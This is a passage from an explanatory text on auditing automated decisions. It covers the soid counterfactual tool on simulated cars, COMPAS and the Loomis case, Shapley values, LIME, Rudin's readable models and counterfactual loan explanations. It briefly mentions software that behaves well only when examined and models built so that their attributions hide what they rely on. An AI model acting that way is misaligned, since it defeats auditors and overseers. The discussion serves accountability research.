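The car *might* have waited if it waits in at least one permitted case, and it *would* have waited if it waits in all of them. Both are true in the example, because at 12 metres the car waits when there is a left signal and when there is no signal. If the investigator also lets the distance range from 5 to 30 metres, the car still might have waited, but it is false that it would have, because it moves at 25 metres.

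A "would" answer therefore depends on which cases the investigator permits. The distinction comes from the philosopher David Lewis, and theories like his give special weight to the situations most similar to what happened. Judson and colleagues doubt that anyone could define a good measure of similarity for complex programs and traffic, so they trust the investigator to choose relevant cases. A poor choice can produce a worthless answer. For example, if the conditions contradict each other, no case is left and every "would" statement is true.

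In every question, events before the chosen moment stay as they were, and after it everything outside the car stays frozen while the software reaches its decision. The answers therefore describe what the software would have decided. Since soid has no model of traffic, it cannot determine whether a different decision would have prevented the collision.

### Three cars in a simulator

Judson and colleagues tested the method on three simulated cars that shared most of their code. They trained each car by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. For a collision, the reasonable car lost 2,000 points, the impatient car lost nothing and the crash-seeking car gained 5,000. The tool analysed the cars' code and logs, but not the simulator. The results follow, with average times on one workstation.

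| Question | Reasonable | Impatient | Crash-seeking | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it move, as the log shows? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 seconds |
| Might it have waited with another signal? | Yes | No | No | 8 seconds |
| The same, with a third car nearby | Yes | No | No | 16–17 seconds |
| Might it have waited if the other car's signal and position could both vary? | Yes | No | Yes | 2–5 minutes |

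The last row was meant to test whether the car would lie in wait, but the reasonable car's answer is yes, not the no that the theory predicted. The test was broader than the original question because it left the other car's signal free as well as its position, so it included all the cases in which the reasonable car had already waited. The three patterns of answers still differ, so the cars can be told apart. A proper test of the original question would set the signal to "none" and permit only positions in which the other car had not yet reached the junction.

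Letting the position vary made the analysis 20 to 30 times slower, mainly because the symbolic run had 19 paths instead of three. Judson and colleagues concede that this could seriously limit practical use, since questions about learned systems naturally involve ranges of numbers. The third car doubled the time, even though it was irrelevant to the decision and added no paths. The public code for *soid* includes the crash scenario, so other people can use it to test their own questions.

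### An error in the surrounding software

The second test involved a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes/no questions. Judson and colleagues trained it to classify people's health risk. One of its inputs is body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The program around the tree calculates the index from pounds and inches without converting them, so the result is about 703 times too small. For someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 68 inches tall, the correct index is 38 and the program's is 0.054. The tree may then classify a high-risk person as low risk.

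In the test case, soid took under a second to confirm that the program had classed a 250-pound person as low risk. It took another four seconds to establish that some other weight would have changed the result to high risk. The second finding shows that weight affects the outcome but doesn't identify the mistake. The weight the solver returns is a better clue. If the tree's threshold were an index of 30, for example, someone 68 inches tall would have to weigh about 139,000 pounds to reach it.

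An auditor who inspected only the tree would find nothing wrong, because the tree correctly handles the numbers it receives. Methods that explain decisions to rejected applicants often examine only the model, so they would miss the error too. Anyone could have noticed the problem without a solver by entering a few different weights into the complete program, as Sarah Meredith did with the liver app, and seeing that plausible changes made surprisingly little difference.

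### Can a car lie?

Judson and colleagues claim one advantage over human testimony: "while the human can lie, the car cannot". They have a point, because the solver proves its answers and coaching cannot change them. But the proofs are about a formula, and people supply what goes into it.

The method assumes that the log is genuine and that the program under analysis is the one that drove the car. A company facing a lawsuit often holds both. After the Key Largo crash, Tesla said for years that it could not find data that its car had uploaded. A company could also hand over a program that behaves well only when examined, like the software that let some diesel cars pass emissions tests. Judson and colleagues suggest two safeguards: logging systems that hold whoever records the data accountable, and cryptographic proof that a particular program produced a particular output. The tool also assumes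 that the program is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing with the same inputs.

A log can accurately record what the car detected and still be wrong about what was on the road. If the car detected a reflection as a turn signal, every answer to a "what if" question would be based on a signal that never existed.

The answers also depend on what the investigator thinks to ask. When the solver finds no case in which the car waits, the result is far stronger evidence than a long run of tests because it covers every permitted case, but it covers only the question asked. An investigator who never imagined that a car might wait for a chance to crash would ask only about the signal, and would mistake the crash-seeking car for an impatient one.

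"What if" questions can also show that another machine is partly to blame. Judson and colleagues describe, but don't test, another example in which a truck hides a pedestrian from the car, and the computer managing the junction warns the car of a cyclist instead. The car sees the pedestrian too late. If the warning made the car brake, and a correct warning would have made it brake harder, much of the blame belongs to the junction's computer. If neither warning would have made a difference, the car is the only machine at fault.

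### Larger neural networks

Many modern systems rely on deep neural networks, which Judson and colleagues left for future work. In a common design, each neuron either passes on a positive signal or outputs zero, so it acts like a branch in a program. A network with *n* such neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of branches, so one with 300 neurons can have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

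Specialised verifiers avoid listing all the combinations. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the leading approach. The verifier quickly calculates a range that is certain to contain the network's output. If the whole range is acceptable, the proof is finished. If the range is too wide to tell, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones, for which it can calculate narrower ranges. The number of smaller problems can still become unmanageable.

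Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the best verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for some properties, such as whether small changes to an input can alter the output. Going beyond a few million remains difficult. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents an exact verifier for changes to a limited number of inputs, with results for networks of up to thousands of neurons, and leaves language models to future work. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on an annual contest between such tools, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem.

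These tools also give up something that soid provides. It analyses the code that runs, whereas most network verifiers analyse an idealised network with perfect arithmetic. Manino and colleagues illustrate the difference with SoftSign, a function that some networks use:

$$\text{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{1+|x|}$$

In exact arithmetic its value never falls as *x* rises, but in the usual 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at a number very slightly above 15. Rounding errors can accumulate through a network and invalidate a proof about the idealised version. They also complicated the scoring of the contest. Ladner and colleagues explain that, under the rules before 2026, the allowance for rounding meant that two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct.

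General-purpose software verifiers take rounding into account. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict on 11% and the wrong one on 3%. None could reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time. An auditor can therefore get proofs about fairly large idealised networks or small pieces of real code, but not yet about the complete software of a modern car.

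A car that drives directly from camera images raises a further problem because it has no separate input for a turn signal. The investigator would have to define "the same scene with a different signal" as a set of permitted pixel values, and there is no obvious formula for that. The investigator can still edit the images and rerun the software. If the car waits in one of the edited scenes, it might have waited had the signal been different. But the investigator can't prove that it would have waited in every such scene, however many they test.

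### Purpose as a pattern of behaviour

Judson and colleagues judge intention in software by the standard that courts apply to people. They point out that a court can't replay a defendant's thoughts, so it finds that someone caused harm on purpose if the facts show that they acted as a person with that purpose would. They call this a functionalist view of intention, and it lets them avoid the question of whether a computer can have intentions. They regard today's systems as "fancy toasters" whose owners or makers must answer for them, so a finding that a car acted like a crash-seeker is a finding about what a company put on the road. Such a finding matters because people resent deliberate harm more than accidents. As the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes put it, "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked".

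But a car that nobody built to cause crashes could produce the same answers as the crash-seeking one. Suppose one bug makes a car ignore turn signals, and another makes it hesitate whenever a vehicle is just outside the junction. A different turn signal would not have made it wait, but arriving first would have. An investigator could test for this by checking whether the car also hesitates when the other vehicle is parked and can't be lured into the junction. Each such question can rule out an explanation, but only one the investigator has thought of. The simulation was easier than a real case because the researchers had built all three cars and knew there were no others.

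Some of the same researchers have tried to measure how purposeful behaviour looks. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare a system's behaviour with the behaviour most likely to bring about a given outcome. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the score, called the intention quotient, as

$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{actual}} - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

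where $P_{\text{actual}}$ is the probability of the outcome given how the system behaves, and the other two are the lowest and highest probabilities that any available behaviour would give. Suppose that from a certain point the safest driving carries a 10% risk of a crash, the most dangerous 80%, and the car's own driving 73%. The score is 0.63/0.70, or 0.9, so the car is driving almost as if it were trying to crash. On black ice the three figures might be 88%, 90% and 89.8%. The score is again 0.9, but no driving could have changed the risk by more than two percentage points. *Towards Responsible AI* therefore treats behaviour as insufficient evidence of intention where the system's actions have little effect on the outcome.

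Unlike CLEAR, the quotient needs a model of traffic to supply the probabilities. It also can't identify a car's purpose from a single moment. Pulling out at the junction was both the quickest way across and the most likely way to crash, so a car trying to cross quickly could score as high as one trying to crash. Telling them apart still requires asking about a different situation.

Courts that infer a person's purpose can also look at motives, messages and past conduct, and software development leaves records too. An investigator who obtained the training files for the crash-seeking car would find the 5,000-point reward for collisions, which is better evidence of what its makers wanted than any answer from the solver. If the files instead showed a 2,000-point penalty, the same behaviour would suggest a defect. Judson and colleagues leave open how a court should treat a car that acts like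 a crash-seeker when the company's documents show that the company wanted a safe car.

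## The COMPAS score and explanations that weigh each input

Judson and colleagues could investigate their simulated cars' decisions because they had the code. Eric Loomis could not inspect the code of COMPAS, a program that rated him a high risk to the public before a Wisconsin judge sentenced him.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely people are to reoffend. Northpointe, a private company, designed it to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders, but judges also began to use its scores at sentencing. The program uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently.

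### What Loomis could and could not check

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His scores were high on all three COMPAS scales in a report prepared for sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

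Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he had a right to accurate information at sentencing and could not check a secret formula. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he could see his scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers on file, such as 12 earlier arrests, but not how COMPAS weighed the answers, which Northpointe treats as a trade secret.

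The court thought this was enough, because Loomis could correct a wrong answer and argue that other facts made the scores inaccurate. But without the weights, he could not tell whether a wrong answer had affected his scores. The two sides also disagreed about how the program used his sex. Loomis said that being male counted as a risk factor, while the state said that COMPAS only compared him with other men. The court never established which was true, but held that using sex made the predictions more accurate and did not violate his rights.

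The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A score can help a judge divert a low-risk offender from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the terms of that supervision. It cannot determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it cannot be the deciding factor on whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

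- Northpointe has kept the weights and the calculation secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

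These limits are hard to apply because, for a defendant on the borderline between prison and probation, deciding whether supervision is safe is nearly the same as deciding whether to imprison him.

At sentencing, the trial judge named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation. He later said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied partly on that statement. Nobody could test it, because a person's decision cannot be run again without the score.

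Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the program worked and received few answers, yet they had refused a brief from Northpointe. Equivant, which now sells the program, reported the ruling favourably in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, under a headline saying that the court "affirms" the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

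### Dividing a risk score between its causes

Had Northpointe disclosed its formula, Loomis would probably have asked which of his answers had raised his scores most. Feature attribution is meant to answer this. Suppose a much simpler model uses only two factors and predicts these risks of reoffending:

| | No prior arrests | Prior arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Not young | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Young | 0.3 | 0.7 |

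A young defendant with prior arrests gets a score of 0.7, which is 0.6 more than someone with neither factor. Youth alone adds 0.2 and prior arrests alone add 0.1, so half of the rise appears only when both are present. An attribution has to divide that half between the two factors somehow.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide the rise in risk among the factors by adding them one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. If youth comes first, it raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3, a contribution of 0.2. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.7, a contribution of 0.5. The average is 0.35. Prior arrests contribute 0.1 when they come first and 0.4 when they come second, for an average of 0.25. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.6, as Shapley values always do.

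For a set *N* of *n* factors, the Shapley value of factor *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *S* is a group of factors, |*S*| is the number of factors in it, and *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction with only those factors. The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when factor *i* is added to the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the factors in *S*, and no others, come before *i*.

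A simpler method removes one factor at a time from the defendant's actual case. Removing youth lowers the risk from 0.7 to 0.2, a drop of 0.5. Removing prior arrests instead lowers it to 0.3, a drop of 0.4. The two drops add up to 0.9, more than the whole rise, because each includes the 0.3 that arises only when both factors are present.

Both methods are correct, but Shapley values divide the rise between the factors, while removal measures how far the prediction would fall if one factor were absent. Suppose the defendant's prior arrests belong to another man with the same name. The defendant's lawyer needs the removal figure of 0.4, because correcting the file would lower his predicted risk from 0.7 to 0.3. If she subtracted the Shapley value of 0.25 instead, she would wrongly expect a predicted risk of 0.45.

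Shapley values also depend on the baseline used for comparison. When the same defendant is compared with a young person who has no prior arrests, his youth contributes nothing and his arrests account for the whole difference of 0.4. A report that gives Shapley values is therefore incomplete unless it also states the baseline.

With many factors, the exact calculation becomes impossible. COMPAS uses more than 130, which can form over 10³⁹ groups. Programs such as KernelSHAP, from the SHAP family of tools, therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of these groups.

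### Fitting a simple model near one case

LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of a case and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to these predictions, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. The explanation consists of the weights in this formula.

In the two-factor example there are only four possible cases. Suppose each one counts half as much for every factor that differs from the defendant's, so the cases with one change have a weight of 1/2 and the case with two changes has a weight of 1/4. The best-fitting formula is then

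$$\text{risk} \approx -0.03 + 0.40 \times \text{youth} + 0.30 \times \text{prior arrests}$$

where each factor is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The results change with the weighting:

| Weight of a case for each factor changed | Youth | Prior arrests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all cases count equally) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Close to 0 | About 0.50 | About 0.40 |

The first row matches the Shapley values, and the last matches the results of removing one factor at a time. With more than two factors, equal weights don't generally give Shapley values. Whoever runs LIME chooses the weighting, so two analysts can explain the same defendant's score differently without either making a mistake.

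The fitted formula is also only an approximation of the model. It gives the defendant a risk of 0.67 instead of the model's 0.70, and it gives someone with neither factor a risk slightly below zero, which is impossible. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends checking how closely LIME's formula follows the original model near the case being explained.

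### When attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often such differences arise in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They also trained several models, including a neural network, on the records of 4,937 defendants. The models used seven facts, including age, sex, race and number of prior crimes, to predict whether COMPAS would rate a person high or low risk.

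The researchers applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that measure how the output responds to changes in the inputs. They scored each pair of methods on how similarly the two ranked the seven facts, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative scores for multiple defendants, meaning that facts that ranked high under one method tended to rank low under the other.

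The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word was an input. Most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On photographs, however, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked image regions very similarly, with an average score of 0.90. Two other methods, which ranked individual pixels, scored 0.001 against each other.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. In 68% of their responses, the participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which one they would rely on, many chose based on the method's theory or publication date, or on which explanation better matched their intuition. Of the fourteen who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven settled them with a personal rule of thumb, five had no clear way to settle them, and only two suggested measuring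 which explanation was more faithful.

That is a small sample, but people who choose an explanation by intuition tend to favour a plausible one over a faithful one, a mistake Jacovi and Goldberg warn about.

Some of the disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods often compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". The 0.35 and 0.50 for youth are an example. The paper recommends checking that both methods explain the same output and make the same comparison before treating a difference as a fault. An auditor can also run one method repeatedly on the same case to measure how much its attributions vary by chance. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) does this, and calls a change large only if it exceeds 95% of those chance variations.

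Agreement between methods is useful but limited evidence. *XALIGN* (2026) found that three methods gave similar patterns for inputs such as the size and length of a loan in German credit data. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a quirk of one method, but doesn't show that a longer loan causes anyone to default. Methods can also share a weakness. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) changed inputs and checked whether predictions moved in the direction the attributions implied, and found that neither LIME nor SHAP always got the direction right.

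Changing the model can change an attribution even when the predictions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) investigates why by applying SHAP to different kinds of models whose predictions agree. Attributions also depend on the method used. When *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* compared similarly accurate models on two datasets, SHAP gave pairs of models different top inputs in 10–12% of cases, while LIME almost never did. LIME's simple formulas tend to pick out the same dominant input for every model, so they can hide differences that SHAP preserves. A developer can also deliberately build a model whose attributions hide what it relies on.

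### Do attributions help people catch mistakes?

An attribution could be perfectly faithful and still not help a judge notice that a prediction is wrong. To test this, researchers need a model whose mistakes they already know. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) creates one by training a model of bicycle demand on incomplete data. Participants see plots of how much each input contributes, then pick from six options the range of values where they think the model is badly wrong. The correct answer is the range where it differs most from a model trained on all the data.

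Results for attributions are mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that explanations sometimes help people reject bad advice, but can also make them rely more on a system whether or not it is right. An explanation that made a judge more confident in a wrong score would be worse than no explanation.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a large experiment on image classifiers that tested attributions, which highlight the parts of a picture that matter most. None of the attribution methods tested helped participants understand why a classifier failed. More faithful attributions did no better than less faithful ones. The proposed reason is that a highlighted region shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what that evidence was. For instance, a highlighted ear could mean that the shape, the colour or the fur mattered.

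Examples may help more. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) uses attributions to choose typical examples of each category that resemble the current case. In its user study, non-experts got better at detecting the model's errors and remained equally confident in its correct answers. A judge could similarly compare a defendant with past defendants who shared the factors that mattered most, but the benefit may not carry over to a courtroom and should be tested there first.

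### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts and hospitals should use models simple enough to read instead of explaining complicated ones. She points out that an explanation of a complicated model can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would reproduce every calculation, and people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it may not know which kind of case they have.

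Matching every prediction is not enough, because an explanation can reach the same results by a different calculation. Her example is the best-known criticism of COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and reported that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. ProPublica also fitted a formula to the scores and concluded that they depended on race after allowing for age and criminal record.

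Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed COMPAS and found that its scores seemed to change nonlinearly with age, whereas ProPublica's formula assumed a straight line. Once they accounted for this, the scores did not necessarily depend on race. Age differs between racial groups in the data, so a formula that models age incorrectly can attribute an effect of age to race.

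This undermines ProPublica's explanation, but not its count of wrong predictions, which doesn't depend on any theory of how COMPAS works. Rudin and colleagues also show that a model using only age is just as unfair by ProPublica's measure. People can therefore object to COMPAS's unequal errors even if race isn't used in the calculation, but they would have to object to the age-only model too.

As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin offers a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

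1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in the Broward County data by searching for the list *f* that minimises

$$\text{share of people misclassified by } f + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

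The number λ sets the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The final "otherwise" doesn't count as a rule, so this list has three. Rudin reports that the list's rates of false alarms and missed arrests are similar to those of COMPAS.

A defendant can check this model in a minute. If Loomis's 12 earlier arrests counted as prior offences, the model would predict an arrest whatever his age, and he would know which fact to dispute. Fewer inputs also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of files with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of files with three entries.

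Rudin expects readable models to work well in many fields because, with limited data, many different models are usually almost equally accurate. The larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Krishna and colleagues were studying something else, but their results fit her argument. Their logistic regression (the method behind RisCanvi) and their neural network both predicted COMPAS's ratings with 84% accuracy. On loan applications, logistic regression was 74% accurate and the network 70%, but with only 200 test cases the gap could be due to chance.

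She proposes that the law forbid secret or unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate a readable model would be. Either requirement would force a company like Northpointe to compare its model with a readable one. It has little commercial reason to do so otherwise, because few customers would pay for three rules they could copy.

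### Lost accuracy and bad objectives

COMPAS's accuracy is fairly easy to match. A New York study cited in Abrahamson's opinion in the Loomis case found it 71% accurate, and in another study a model with just four inputs predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. These results make it hard to defend using COMPAS, but they don't show that readable models can match the best complex ones in other fields.

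The hardest cases are images and sound, where no single input means much by itself. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought major gains there. She describes a partly readable network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow. She says it is about as accurate as the original networks. But the network still has to learn what makes two heads similar, and that calculation is much harder to inspect than a person's age. If a readable model for detecting tumours missed more of them, many patients would reasonably prefer the opaque one.

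Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, but she considers this a small burden compared with the harm of a flawed decision. Publishing a model's rule lets people check it for errors but doesn't ensure that anyone will find them. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes.

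A readable rule can also have a bad objective. Rudin's model predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 30-year-old man with three prior offences. Many people think youth is a reason for leniency, and they would object to this rule however accurate it was. The model also predicts arrests, not crimes. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they will arrest its residents more often for the same behaviour, and a model trained on arrests will rate those residents as riskier.

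The formula behind the rules also gives every mistake the same weight, whether it is wrongly predicting an arrest or failing to predict one. By the reasoning used for the fire alarm, that means predicting an arrest whenever its probability exceeds 50%. Someone who thinks wrongly labelling a person dangerous is nine times as bad as failing to predict an arrest would require a probability above 90%, and might need different rules.

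Even a perfect forecast would give a judge only part of the information needed for sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court called risk scores a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because punishment also depends on how blameworthy the crime was. None of the three rules includes the crime for which the person is being sentenced. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of that crime into account either, and many judges may not know that.

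## A refused loan and the smallest change that would reverse it

A feature attribution would show Eric Loomis how much each of his answers added to his risk score. Someone refused a loan may have a more practical question about what would have to be different for the bank to approve it. Counterfactual explanations are meant to answer that question.

Suppose a bank calculates

$$\text{score} = 0.05 \times \text{income (in £1,000s)} - 0.8 \times \text{missed payments} - 1$$

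and approves anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and two missed payments scores 2 − 1.6 − 1 = −0.6, so the bank refuses. With an income of £52,000 the score would have been exactly 0, and with one missed payment fewer it would have been 0.2. Either change would have reversed the refusal.

The bank can therefore truthfully blame the refusal on either the applicant's income or the missed payments. Either explanation is easy to verify by running the program again with the altered figures. But the two explanations name different causes, and nothing in the formula makes one of them the real reason.

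### What counterfactual explanations are for

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations give such explanations for automated decisions, including favourable ones. The explanations are meant to help people understand why they got a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. None of this requires the organisation to reveal its code or the applicant to understand it.

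The second aim matters most when the bank's information about the applicant is wrong. A company may hold tens of thousands of items about one person, and someone who doesn't know which of them affected the decision would have to check them all. An applicant who learns that one fewer missed payment would have got the loan approved knows to check the payment record first.

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues solve

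$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here *x* is the applicant's actual inputs, *x*′ is an altered version, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for that version, and *y*′ is the score the applicant needs, which is 0 for the loan. The squared term penalizes missing that score, and the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) penalizes changes to the applicant's actual inputs. The number λ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second. In practice, a program starts with a small λ, finds the best *x*′, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

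Suppose that only income can change and that each extra £10,000 counts as one unit of distance. When λ is 10, the best answer is an income of £50,000, which scores −0.1. When λ is 100, it is £51,800, which scores −0.01. The answer approaches £52,000 as λ grows but stays below it, so the bank should round up before giving the applicant a figure.

With a complicated model, the search can stop at an answer that is better than any nearby but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

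### Measuring the smallest change

Pounds and missed payments have no common unit, so someone has to decide how much of one equals how much of the other. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD*ₖ*, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values for input *k* and the median value. If the bank's customers typically differ from the median by £10,000 in income and by one missed payment, then earning £12,000 more is a change of 1.2 units and one missed payment fewer is a change of 1. The bank would then cite the missed payment. If its customers' incomes typically differed by £20,000, the raise would be only 0.6 units and the bank would cite income. The applicant would get a different explanation because of other people's salaries.

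This measure also tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, which makes the explanation short. Summing the squared differences instead, without rescaling them, spreads the change across every input. For the loan, the smallest change would then be about £47 more income and 0.75 fewer missed payments.

Wachter and colleagues got similarly nonsensical results from a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for changes that would give each of five students an exactly average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search set race to values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data coded race only as 0 for white or 1 for black. When they restricted race to those two values, the search produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

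With the measure above and race again restricted to 0 or 1, the search changed only the exam score for the three white students, and only the exam score and race for the two black students. The two changes of race show that the network marked black students down. The white students' explanations don't reveal this, although they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether it did.

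The altered case must be close to the original and must also be one that could exist. Much the same search can find changes to a photograph that people can barely see but that make an image classifier give it a completely different label. The altered photographs seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images, and Wachter and colleagues don't think counterfactuals can yet reliably explain decisions about images.

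### Acting on the explanation

An applicant who tries to earn £52,000 relies on several assumptions that the explanation leaves out. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes them.

The change has to be possible. An applicant can't undo a missed payment, so "one missed payment fewer" is useful advice only if the record is wrong or old entries eventually drop off it. A higher income is possible, but a raise, a new job and longer hours take different amounts of time. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, and six more months in the same job would also secure the loan, the applicant would do better to wait.

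Finding the smallest change also requires a way to compare different kinds of change. In one lender's data, an extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income, while in a competitor's it might be equivalent to $10,000. Neither figure measures how hard the change would be for a particular applicant. Someone caring for a new baby may find it much harder to change jobs than someone who isn't, even if the lender's formula treats them the same.

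The assumption most likely to mislead is that one input can change while the others stay the same. Suppose the bank also counts years in the current job:

$$\text{score} = 0.05 \times \text{income} - 0.8 \times \text{missed payments} + 0.1 \times \text{years in job} - 1.5$$

An applicant with five years in the job, an income of £40,000 and two missed payments still scores −0.6, and £52,000 would still be enough if nothing else changed. The outcome depends on how the applicant gets there:

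| What the applicant does | Income | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the explanation exactly | £52,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Takes a better-paid job elsewhere | £52,000 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stays two years and gets a raise | £48,000 | 7 | 0 |

The applicant who changes jobs does what the bank suggested and is refused again, while the one who stays needs £4,000 less than the bank said. Barocas and colleagues point out that an applicant may not even know that years in the job affect the decision, because a short explanation lists only what to change. The applicant may also have good reasons to move that the bank doesn't know about, such as better health insurance.

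An applicant who goes beyond the suggested change could end up worse off. For example, a model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have stayed five or more. The interest rate usually matters too, so a change that secures a loan at a high rate may be useless to someone who can only afford a low one.

Finally, the model has to stay the same. Lenders regularly retrain their models, for instance after a recession or when borrowers change their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. If the bank lowered every score by 0.3, the applicant who had reached £52,000 would be 0.3 short. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could keep using the old model for that person, or agree by contract to approve the loan if the applicant makes the change within a set time. This would make the explanation much more valuable, but the bank would sometimes have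 to lend to people whom its newer model rates as too risky.

### Approval is not repayment

Even if the bank kept its promise to approve the loan once the inputs changed, it could not guarantee that the applicant would repay. Whether the applicant's finances improve depends on why the inputs changed.

Suppose that among people with this applicant's income, 20% of those with two missed payments default on a loan, compared with 10% of those with one. If the bank recorded one of the two payments as missed by mistake, the applicant always belonged in the 10% group, and correcting the record makes the prediction more accurate. But if the applicant really missed both and persuades a company to delete one of the entries, the bank will predict a 10% risk when the true figure may still be 20%. The deletion changes the record but not the payment history, just as the wet cloth changed the temperature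 sensor's reading but not the temperature of the warehouse. Both applicants made the change the explanation described, and their records are now identical.

Income works the same way. A permanent raise makes repayment easier, while a few weeks of overtime before applying may only increase the figure on the form. A lender that tells people to increase their income usually means the permanent raise, but both improve the applicant's score.

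### Which true explanation the bank gives

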